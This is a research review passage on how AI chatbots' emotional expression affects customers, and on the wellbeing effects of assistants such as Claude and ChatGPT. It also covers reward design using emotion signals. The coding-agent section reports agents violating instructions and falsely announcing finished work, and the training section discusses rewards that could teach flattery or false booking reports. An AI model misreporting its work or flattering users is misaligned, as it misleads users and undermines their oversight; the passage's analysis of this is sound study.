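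With AI voice assistants, Efthymiou and colleagues found a benefit only when something went wrong. Their empathic version picked up emotion in the caller's voice, acknowledged it in words and adjusted its own tone. It did about as well as the neutral version in smooth conversations, but better after repeated misunderstandings:

| Measure after misunderstandings | Neutral assistant | Empathic assistant |
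|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.36 | 4.34 |
| Verbal aggression reported by callers | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| Sentiment of callers' words | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Change in vocal anger per message | +0.00077 | −0.00019 |

The two anger trends differ by about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the trends reflect how callers felt. People tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to, so a gentle assistant may get gentler answers from callers who are just as annoyed. Sympathy also invites replies such as "thank you", which raise the sentiment score. One of the researchers works for Hume AI, whose technology both ran the assistant and measured the anger. However, satisfaction was also much higher, and that result doesn't depend on Hume AI's software.

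Other recent experiments suggest that a chatbot's empathy can instead worsen customers' reactions. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang ran three, one of them with a live chatbot built on a large language model. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) reports that messages acknowledging and mirroring customers' negative emotions often triggered reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or oversteps a boundary. Customers then thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied. The same kind of empathy still helped when it came from a person, according to another University of South Florida summary.

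One possible explanation is that the effect of sympathy depends on what it is about. In earlier laboratory experiments, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, found suggestive evidence that sympathy for a customer's bad experience with a purchase made a chatbot seem warmer and improved ratings of the service. Sympathy about the chatbot's own failure made it seem less competent and lowered those ratings. This can't explain the bank experiment, where empathy helped even though the failures were the assistant's own. But that assistant spoke instead of typing, and it always solved the problem in the end. An experiment that varied both the medium and the outcome with one system could show which matters.

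Until then, a company would be wise to keep acknowledgement brief and connect it to the problem. "You've had to tell me that twice, and I've now corrected the date" shows that the chatbot has understood, without claiming to know how the customer feels. Telling customers that they sound furious is riskier, because people in the 2026 experiments disliked having a machine recognise their emotions.

People may welcome that recognition when their feelings are the reason for the conversation. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes research on chatbots that help employees deal with anger at work. Acknowledging the feelings first reduced people's resistance to the technology. When a customer wants a refund, though, the same acknowledgement may only delay it.

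### Apologies, explanations and blame

After a mistake, a company can offer something tangible, such as a refund, or only words, such as an apology or an explanation. *The feeling skills gap* (Girão Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) summarises 14 earlier studies of how AI agents do this. The results suggest that no single form of words works best in every situation.

Time pressure changed how customers reacted in several of these experiments. Song and colleagues found in 2023 that customers were more satisfied when thanked than when apologised to, but the difference was smaller when they were in a hurry. In a 2024 study of voice agents, Zaki and Al-Romeedy found that gestures without compensation made customers more forgiving when they had time but less forgiving when they didn't.

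The best message also depends on whom the customer blames. In experiments by Haupt and colleagues, asking for the customer's understanding worked better when the failure seemed to be the chatbot's fault, or when the chatbot had failed twice. When customers thought they had caused the problem, a message focused on the solution worked better. This seems sensible, because a customer who typed the wrong date mainly needs help correcting it. Zhou and Chang found that explanations worked better when the process had gone wrong, and emotional messages when the outcome was bad.

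These experiments measured satisfaction, forgiveness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Huang (2021) looked at emotional reactions more directly in a doctoral thesis on voice assistants. After a bad outcome, customers who saw the assistant as warm reacted better emotionally and were more willing to come back. A lively way of speaking combined with warm, expressive words worked best.

Kind words seem to matter most when customers aren't offered money. Michael Paul and a colleague ran five experiments in which a restaurant's service robot made a mistake. Rutsatz (2026) reports that a human-like voice could make customers feel more supported and improve their view of the service when the restaurant couldn't or shouldn't offer compensation. This supports responding to customers' feelings even when the problem isn't repaired, although a robot at the table is quite different from a chatbot.

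In the two experiments of *Who did what and when?*, customers were less satisfied and less inclined to return when a chatbot made amends than when an employee did. The difference was smaller for economic compensation than for apologies and similar gestures, presumably because a refund is worth the same whoever sends it. Acting immediately also reduced the chatbot's disadvantage with such gestures. A company that can issue automatic refunds should therefore probably do so before working on the wording of its apologies.

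### Cheerful chatbots

Companies have long trained employees to sound pleased to help, because customers tend to rate cheerful service more highly. In *Bots with Feelings* (2023), Han, Yin and Zhang tested whether this works for chatbots. Their cheerful chatbot said it was "delighted" or "happy" to help and used more exclamation marks than the neutral one.

Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes three experiments. In the first, 155 people asked about an item missing from an order and got a cheerful or neutral reply from what they believed was either a person or a chatbot. Cheerfulness improved service ratings when participants thought the reply came from a person, but had no detectable effect when they thought it came from a chatbot. With about 39 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly ±0.4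 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In the second, 88 people imagined returning a textbook. Those who wanted a friendly relationship with a service agent liked the cheerful chatbot, while those who saw the exchange as a transaction rated the service worse because the chatbot was cheerful. But participants reported these attitudes only after the chat, so the chatbot may have influenced their answers.

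The third experiment, with 177 students, examined why cheerfulness had so little effect. In Delve's interview *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Elizabeth Han explains that the chatbot's cheerfulness did improve customers' moods, as a cheerful person's would. But customers expect machines to have no feelings, and they gave lower ratings when the chatbot violated that expectation. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a company that only asked for ratings would conclude that cheerfulness did nothing, and one that only measured mood would miss the negative effect.

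The experiments predate the spread of ChatGPT, and people may since have got used to machines that express emotion. If so, such machines should violate their expectations less. The more recent finding that empathy from a chatbot can cause reactance suggests that the violation hasn't disappeared, though the later experiments tested replies to bad moods instead of routine cheerfulness.

### A human face for an angry customer

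Many companies also give their chatbots a name and a face. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) argue that this backfires with angry customers, who expect a human-like chatbot to be more capable. When it disappoints them, they are more willing than calm customers to blame and punish it.

In the experiments, people recruited online read a story about a problem with a camera and imagined being the customer. They then used a simulated chat, partly by picking answers from menus. The chatbot was called either the Automated Customer Service Center or "Jamie", which had a face and said "I". The chat ended without a clear solution in all but one condition.

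| Imagined situation | Measure | Plain | Human-like | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 2.58 | 2.09 | −0.4 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 3.16 | 3.44 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 1.90 | 2.53 | +0.6 |
| Angry | Opinion of the company, 1–7 | 5.06 | 4.28 | −0.5 |
| Angry | Intention to buy, 1–7 | 3.57 | 2.73 | −0.5 |

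A company that measured only valence would group sad and angry customers together and give both the same chatbot, which would be wrong for one of the groups because the effect reverses for sadness.

When the chatbot fully answered the customer's questions, angry people thought as well of the company with Jamie as with the plain version, but the evidence that fully answering the questions made the difference was borderline (p = 0.07). In another experiment, warning people not to expect too much because the chatbot was "just a bot" removed both the difference in expectations and the penalty for looking human. Being honest and modest about what a chatbot can do has no downside, so it is worth trying even if expectations don't fully explain the penalty.

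Some results cast doubt on the explanation. People expected more of Jamie beforehand (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7) and judged the two versions about equally afterwards. But the disappointment was no greater among angry people than among calm ones, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much expectations affected their intentions to buy.

The "neutral" story in the satisfaction experiment wasn't very neutral either. In a pretest, people expected it to leave their combined anger and frustration at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for the angry story, so the experiment compared annoyed customers with more annoyed ones. The experiment on buying used a better contrast, with 3.63 for the neutral story and 5.46 for the angry one.

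Participants who read about being passed from one representative to another may also feel a different anger from customers who experience it. Crolic and colleagues therefore also analysed 461,689 real chats with a telephone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name and face. Addressing the chatbot by name more often was linked to lower ratings among customers who used angry words, but not among those who didn't.

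This is useful support from real customers, but the company assigned nothing at random, and only 7.5% of the chats had a rating. Customers may also have used the chatbot's name because it was failing, as people do when they tell someone off. The analysis accounted for the software's estimate of how well it had understood them, but that only partly addresses the problem.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* combined 82 samples and found that making chatbots more human-like generally improved customers' responses, but not their negative attitudes, and that the effect depended on the result of the service. Both findings are compatible with human-likeness worsening the responses of angry customers whose problems stay unsolved. This should happen less often with chatbots built on large language models, because they can solve more problems than a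 scripted menu, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it no longer happens when they fail.

### Telling users it's a machine

In a 2024 study by Van der Goot and colleagues, summarised by Girão Carrilho and colleagues, telling participants that they were talking to a chatbot had no significant effect on how human-like or socially present it seemed. The chatbot gave an immediate refund in a friendly tone, and participants cared more about the help and the money than about who had provided them.

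Disclosure mattered more in Hao, Dong and colleagues' *When customers know it's AI* (2025). Participants rated replies to food delivery complaints before and after learning whether a person or a language model had written them. They considered the AI competent at routine complaints but reacted negatively to its human-like sympathy when a complaint was emotionally charged, especially once they knew the source. Participants more familiar with generative AI were more critical, so experience with these systems may not make their sympathy more acceptable.

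The participants were judging replies to other people's complaints, and someone who rates the same message twice can easily guess what the researchers expect to change. Customers whose own dinner arrived cold and who are getting a refund might care less. Still, the contrast between the two studies fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that sympathy from a machine causes more trouble when it is offered instead of a solution.

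Customers' doubts about machines also don't always affect what they buy. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to view these agents less favourably than human ones, but chose them and bought from them about as readily. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026), which draws on that analysis and another one, reports that machines do worse mainly on customers' emotions and perceptions. A company's sales could therefore be healthy even if its customers dislike talking to its chatbot.

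### Handing over to a person

Whether a human agent would do better than a chatbot depends on the task. In three experiments, Girão Carrilho and colleagues compared voice-based AI with human agents who were correcting a mistake. Customers thought the company cared less about them when the AI did it, because the AI seemed less empathetic. This difference appeared only when the task called for emotional skill rather than analysis. A company might therefore let its chatbot trace a missing payment, but have a human agent help a customer who missed a funeral because of a cancelled booking.

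In *Blame the Bot*, angry participants rated the company 4.68 out of 7 when the chat ended unresolved with a promise that a representative would be in touch, compared with 5.36 when the chatbot answered their questions itself. The two versions also differed in how clear the information was, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the promised call alone.

When a chatbot hands a customer over to an employee, the customer deals with both, so comparing the two separately doesn't test the handover. Fan and colleagues (2024) ran the only one of the 14 studies in Girão Carrilho and colleagues' summary that looked at how well a chatbot and an employee worked together. Customers were more likely to stay with the company when both showed a similar degree of empathy, and most likely when both showed a lot. If this holds on live services, a company that makes its chatbot warmer but leaves its staff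 too rushed to be kind could lose customers at the handover.

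## Emotional effects of general-purpose AI assistants

A customer is usually done with a service chatbot in minutes, but people may return to ChatGPT or Claude every day for months, sometimes to talk about how they feel. An assistant can therefore affect a user's mood during one conversation and their life over many conversations. Evidence about mood during a conversation comes mostly from the companies' own logs, while evidence about longer-term effects comes mostly from surveys. Only a few studies are randomized experiments.

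### Sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. It used a language model to select those in which users came to Claude for help with an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice. It excluded writing requests, such as those for stories or social media posts. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

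To see how users' emotions changed, the researchers took conversations with at least six user messages and set roleplay aside. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on five steps from "very negative" (−1) to "very positive" (+1), and the researchers subtracted:

change = sentiment of last three messages − sentiment of first three.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the average emotional change was slightly positive for coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

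Anthropic acknowledges that these ratings capture language in single conversations and can't show whether users felt better or whether any improvement lasted. The ratings would probably rise slightly even if Claude had no effect. The researchers note that people tend to describe their problem first and discuss it in more neutral words later. Extreme moods also fade without help, and many users end with a thank-you. The average excludes users who left before a sixth message, and the study had no comparison group.

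Another problem is that the rating model had to judge tone and ignore the subject. Its instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This measures tone consistently, but it counts a user who grows calmer about a dangerous decision as an improvement. Claude pushed back against something the user said or wanted in fewer than 10% of these conversations, so some users may also have cheered up because Claude told them what they hoped to hear.

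Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, which seems fair for a typical conversation. But the study didn't examine extreme use or delusions, and it didn't follow individual users, so it couldn't have detected someone whose mood improved slightly during each conversation but worsened slightly from week to week.

A later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The most common subjects were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Personal advice can include unemotional questions, such as one about a pension, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't show that emotional use has doubled.

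The share of conversations that are emotional is also a poor measure of how many people have them. Someone who has 99 conversations about work and one about their marriage counts as one of those people, even though only 1% of their conversations are emotional. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

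### Frustration with coding agents

Most conversations with Claude are about work, so a little frustration in those conversations could add up to more than all the emotion in the 2.9%. The best evidence concerns coding agents, which edit a developer's files and run commands.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions. They had a language model look for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 episodes that the logs clearly supported. In 38% of these, the agent had violated an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. (An episode could fall into several categories.)

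About 90% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. A resolution was visible in the logs for only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those resolved episodes the developer had to ask for the correction. The episodes became less frequent over time, but violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. These faults may be especially irritating because the developer has already said what they wanted or believes the job is done.

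*SWE-chat* (2026), which introduced one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, reports that developers pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Yet a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or more. The most common kind of user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details, so much of the pushback may be ordinary supervision.

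Developers are mostly positive about coding with agents. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), they rated their enjoyment of it, compared with coding without agents, at 5.11 out of 6 on average. One said it felt like driving a Formula 1 car. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable and 83% said agents reduced their workload. But 41% of the same group often had agents report that they had finished when parts were missing or broken, and 37% often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused. Another source of strain was reviewing code they hadn't written, which 59% found very or extremely demanding.

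These answers are compatible, because the questions about enjoyment compare agents with coding by hand, which has its own frustrations. A developer can be annoyed with an agent several times a day and still not want to work without it. The surveys also probably under-represent developers who tried agents and gave up. No study yet asks developers how they feel at the moment they push back. Asking them would show how many of those corrections involve frustration.

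### ChatGPT's heaviest users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over logs of more than three million conversations without any person reading them. Each classifier checked for one feature, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name.

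The researchers focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with the assistant. Each day they took the 1,000 users who had sent the most voice messages and added them to a group of "power users", which they compared with randomly chosen voice users. Power users' conversations had more emotional cues of every kind, in some cases more than twice as many.

Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. For the majority of users, most of the emotional cues appeared in less than about 1% of conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users showed them regularly, and a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group, which could still be large. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so one in a thousand would be 400,000 people.

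Phang and colleagues followed the power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, the rate of emotional cues stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small group. The reason for the rise is unclear from the logs. The assistant may have led these users to engage more emotionally, or an event in their lives, such as a divorce, may have given them more to talk about.

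In an earlier sample of about 400,000 logged conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when the researchers later assigned people to voice or text at random, the assistant's messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either version of voice. The difference in the logs therefore probably came largely from who chose to use voice and what they wanted to talk about.

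All these classifiers detect emotional use, not emotional effects. A user who asks for comfort in half of their conversations may be getting better or worse.

### A month-long trial of voice and topic

The second study was a randomised trial. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in return for $100. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of daily task:

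| | Options |
|---|---|
| Version | Text only; a voice with a professional, distant manner; a voice with a more engaging manner |
| Daily task | A personal topic, such as a treasured memory; a practical topic, such as saving money; no set topic |

The study had nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control or that interferes with their lives.

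Phang and colleagues' summary reported that, among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those assigned to voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those assigned to text. It also linked personal topics to more loneliness but less dependence. However, the revised full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of either the ChatGPT version (voice or text) or the topic.

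The phrase "for the same length of time" is a reason to distrust the earlier results. Participants chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them a version, so comparing people with equal use can undo the random assignment. Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness, but is pleasant enough that moderately lonely people use it heavily, while only very lonely people use text heavily. With 100 people in each group and loneliness scored from 1 to 4, the results might be:

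| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 very lonely people (score 3.0) | Heavy use | Heavy use |
| 30 moderately lonely people (2.5) | Light use | Heavy use |
| 50 people who aren't lonely (1.5) | Light use | Light use |
| Average among heavy users | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Average among light users | 1.88 | 1.5 |
| Average of everyone | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Voice users look less lonely at both levels of use, although the two groups are equally lonely overall. Only the comparison in the last row preserves the random assignment. Nobody knows whether this happened in the trial, but the example shows how an adjustment can make an effect appear when there is none.

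The null result makes a large average effect of voice or topic over four weeks unlikely, at least among people willing to finish such a study. With about 327 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, and smaller after adjusting for people's starting levels. The study could easily have missed a small effect, a large effect on a few vulnerable people, or an early effect on dependence or problematic use, which the researchers first measured at the end of the first week.

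Participants as a whole were less lonely after the month but socialised less. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it.

The clearest pattern was that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study. The heaviest users also became more dependent on it and reported more problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign heavy use, and a person with few friends or a bad month has more reason to keep talking to a chatbot. OpenAI itself describes these links as correlations. A company should still look for people in trouble among its heaviest users, even though the correlations don't establish what caused the trouble.

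### Trials that compare chatbots with something else

Some experiments have included people who didn't use a chatbot. Most of these experiments tested AI companions, so the results may not apply to an assistant that mostly answers questions.

In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion did better than a control group. But 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, so survivorship bias may have made the result look too favorable. The researchers sensibly matched participants on demographics and repeated the analysis with people who had missed some days, but people of the same age and sex can still differ in how much they liked the chatbot.

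*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments on AI companions. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students who weren't.

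In another, less encouraging trial, texting a chatbot companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned fellow participant. The comparison put the chatbot at some disadvantage, because the human pairs had briefly met face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But it is arguably the more important comparison, since the main worry about chatbots is what they replace. If a chatbot is better than YouTube but worse than a friend, its effect on a user depends on which of the two they would otherwise have turned to.

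In the week-long experiment, participants who sent more messages had a slightly larger drop in loneliness, the opposite of the pattern in the ChatGPT trial. Perhaps heavy use helps for a week and hurts over a month, or helps with a companion and hurts with an assistant. However, neither correlation establishes that usage affected loneliness, because participants in both studies chose how much to talk. In the week-long experiment, those who were enjoying the conversations may have talked more.

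### A year on Character.AI

Longer studies mostly follow people who have chosen to use chatbots. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted greater use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. If these links are causal, they form a loop in which lonely people talk to a chatbot and become lonelier. But a long illness or a move to a new city could produce the same correlations by leaving people with more free time and fewer friends for months.

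In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how such harm might arise. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and about a year later reached 439 of them again, 331 of whom were still using chatbots. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep using them, to use them more for company, and to disclose more about themselves.

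Early use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the analysis included well-being at the start and current use. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that heavy use continues, takes time away from other people and so lowers well-being. They estimate this path by multiplying its two steps, with everything in standard deviations:

effect through socialising = (use → time with people) × (time with people → well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

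Someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through spending less time with people. The part of the link between use and well-being that socialising doesn't explain is −0.06, which is about three times as large, though not statistically significant. These estimates don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that less time with people mainly explains the link.

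The follow-up survey also measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so the order of events is uncertain. The results are consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but they would look much the same if unhappy people withdrew from their friends first and then started talking to a chatbot.

### When a familiar assistant changes

Companies regularly replace the models behind their assistants. Each change reaches many users at once for reasons unrelated to their lives, so researchers can study it as a natural experiment. In November 2024, 4,076 people answered the survey that accompanied OpenAI's log study, which covered how users felt about changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others.

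Boles describes a much more direct test, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The posts were written in the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than the model it replaced.

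| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Share of loss posts that mention mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also rose. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to the old model, GPT-4o, within days.

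The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in the forums. It is harder to tell how many people were upset, because the figures count posts. If the number of other posts stayed the same, a rise from 13% to 38% would mean about four times as many negative posts, and a rise from 20% to 33% about twice as many. More people may have been unhappy, or the same people may have complained more often, and contented users have little reason to post about an update. De Freitas notes that people on these forums choose to be there and are more likely to be heavy users. He expects the average person to react too, but less strongly.

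The reaction to GPT-5 also mixes different kinds of complaint. A user who lost a trusted confidant and one whose saved prompts stopped working could both write an angry post. Counting posts about loss separately helps to distinguish them, but the count is based on the words people used and isn't a diagnosis. A 30-day window also can't show whether the distress lasted.

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress may be an expected response to the sudden loss of a support service, and partly a matter of consumer protection. This seems right, because a company that encourages people to confide in a product has some responsibility for how it withdraws it, whether or not their grief amounts to a disorder. Advance notice and a period of overlap between the old and new models would be a small burden compared with the distress they might prevent. We can't tell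 from De Freitas's comparison how much notice helps, because although OpenAI announced GPT-5 ahead of time and Replika's change came abruptly, the two groups of users differed in too many other ways.

### Attachment and addiction

The evidence may not justify calling people who grieve for a chatbot attached or addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that applied strict definitions of both terms. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

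In attachment theory, a person with a bond to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Liking a chatbot and using it often are not enough to count as attachment. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite harm. A person who asks ChatGPT for reassurance every evening might not meet any of these conditions for addiction.

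The posts about GPT-5 and Replika are evidence of distress at separation, which is one of the four functions of attachment. Users who seek comfort from a chatbot may be showing another. But studies would have to find all four in the same people to establish attachment, and would need evidence of lost control or harm to establish addiction.

The review's original search records were lost, so the researchers rebuilt the set of studies. They describe the set as non-exhaustive, and other researchers can't fully check what it leaves out. The review found no proof of attachment or addiction in 12 studies, but many of those studies weren't designed to look for it, so some users may still be attached or addicted. The conclusion is a good reason to avoid clinical labels, but it doesn't justify assuming that heavy users are fine.

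Some of the confusion comes from the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales of AI dependence may mix emotional with functional reliance. A programmer who can't meet deadlines without an assistant and a widower who can't sleep without talking to one might both agree that they would feel lost if it disappeared. Time spent with a chatbot is also hard to interpret. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions.

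Newer scales are more specific. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale, tested on 1,259 people, that separately measures emotional closeness to an AI system, use of it in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for it. The editorial also proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than the strength of the bond does. Nobody has shown this yet, but if it is true, researchers could tell an ordinary sense of loss from a problem that needs help.

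### Relief now and harm later

Short experiments in which companions relieve loneliness and long studies in which heavy users are lonelier can both be right. Suppose that talking to an assistant every evening raises a man's mood by 0.3 for two hours, on a scale from −1 to +1. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is a gain of

0.3 × 2 / 16 = 0.04.

Suppose these conversations gradually lead him to stop calling his friends, which lowers his mood by 0.05 all day. He is about 0.01 worse off overall, yet every evening he truthfully reports that the conversation helped. If the assistant had encouraged him to call a friend, he might have felt less comforted that night but better a month later. A single reply can also have different short-term and long-term effects. Praise for a weak job application pleases the applicant until she is rejected, while honest criticism may annoy her for an evening but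 help her get the job.

The numbers are invented, and the lasting effect could as easily be positive, for instance if the conversations give him the confidence to see people more often. Which of these is more common remains unknown, mainly because each kind of study covers only part of the story:

| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of first and last messages | A change of tone within a conversation | Unwritten feelings and everything afterwards |
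| Mood ratings before and after a session | Immediate relief or irritation | Slow changes in habits and friendships |
| Emotional cues in months of logs | Who relies on the assistant more and more | Whether it helps them |
| Questionnaires in a month-long randomised trial | Average effects of the assigned version | Later effects and harm to a small minority |
| Surveys a year apart | Slow changes in well-being that go with use | Which of the two came first |
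| Forum posts around an update | A sudden reaction among vocal users | Quiet users and lasting effects |

A better trial would combine several of these. It would randomly assign people to an assistant or a different activity, ask about their mood before and after sessions, and follow everyone for a year, including those who quit. It would also need to recruit many isolated people because, judging from the logs, any serious effects would probably be concentrated in a small group. Such a trial would be slow, and the company would probably replace the model several times before it ended. By contrast, the goodbye experiments with the companion Jessie took one session per person, and a thumbs-up takes a second, so companies will have far more data on whether a reply pleased someone than on whether it helped them.

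## Training chatbots on emotion and satisfaction signals

Developers can also train a chatbot on signals of users' emotion and satisfaction. The chatbot then learns whatever improves those signals, which might be better service but might also be flattery or falsely reporting that a booking went through. Results from small research systems suggest that rewarding positive emotion in users is fairly safe when task success is also strongly rewarded. It is riskier in general-purpose assistants, because often nobody can check whether their advice was good.

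### Turning an emotion into a reward

Feng and colleagues trained EmoLoop, their booking system from 2024, in conversations with langEmoUS, their emotional user simulator. They converted each emotion e into a number c(e), which is +1 if the user is satisfied, −1 if the user is dissatisfied or abusive, and 0 if the user is neutral. Fear, excitement and apology also score 0 because the system didn't cause them, so a user who arrives worried about a missed flight costs the system no more than a calm one. The emotional reward for the turn is

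emotional reward = β × c(e) − β,

where β sets how much emotion counts. With β = 2, the value Feng and colleagues used, a satisfied turn earns 0, a neutral one −2 and a dissatisfied one −4.

Subtracting β means that even the best possible turn earns nothing, which stops the system from prolonging pleasant talk. The system also loses 1 point for every turn before the last, to encourage efficiency. Without the subtraction, a satisfied turn would earn 2 − 1 = +1, so five extra rounds of pleasantries would raise the total by 5. With it, each of those turns earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the five together lower the total by 5.

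Suppose a conversation has two satisfied, six neutral and two dissatisfied turns. The emotional rewards add up to

2 × 0 + 6 × (−2) + 2 × (−4) = −20.

The task reward is 80 for success or −40 for failure, minus 1 for each of the nine turns before the last. A successful conversation earns 80 − 9 − 20 = 51, and a failed one earns −40 − 9 − 20 = −69.

Emotion counts for much less than success. Over ten turns, it can change the total by at most 40, while success is worth 120 more than failure. A successful conversation that annoyed the user at every turn would still earn 31, compared with −49 for a failed one that pleased the user throughout. As long as the success check is accurate, the system gains little by pleasing users instead of booking their rooms.

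It is less clear how much the emotional reward contributed to EmoLoop's rise in simulated sentiment from 0.337 to 0.405. A version that recognised emotion and received the reward, but couldn't express emotion, reached 0.354, and one that only expressed emotion reached 0.361. Neither of these smaller improvements was significant.

Feng and colleagues also built EmoLLAMA, which recognised and expressed emotion but was trained without reinforcement learning. People rated their sentiment at 4.16 out of 5 after using it, compared with 3.97 for the same system without emotion. So users can get at least some of the benefit without the system being rewarded for how they feel.

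### Comparing replies to the same message

A fixed score for each emotion doesn't account for situations that are bad whatever the system does. If every hotel is full, even the best reply may leave the user unhappy. LUSTER, the later system that Feng and colleagues described in 2025 and revised in 2026, addresses this by comparing replies.

At a given point in a conversation, LUSTER generates six alternative replies. The simulated user reacts to each, and the training program scores the reactions as +1, 0 or −1. The reward for a reply depends on how its score compares with the others:

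emotion advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation.

Suppose two of the six replies leave the simulated user satisfied, three leave it neutral and one leaves it dissatisfied. The average score is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.69. The satisfying replies each get +1.21, the neutral ones −0.24 and the dissatisfying one −1.70. The neutral replies get a slightly negative value because the satisfying ones raise the average above them. If all six get the same reaction, the program discards them because they don't show which reply is better.

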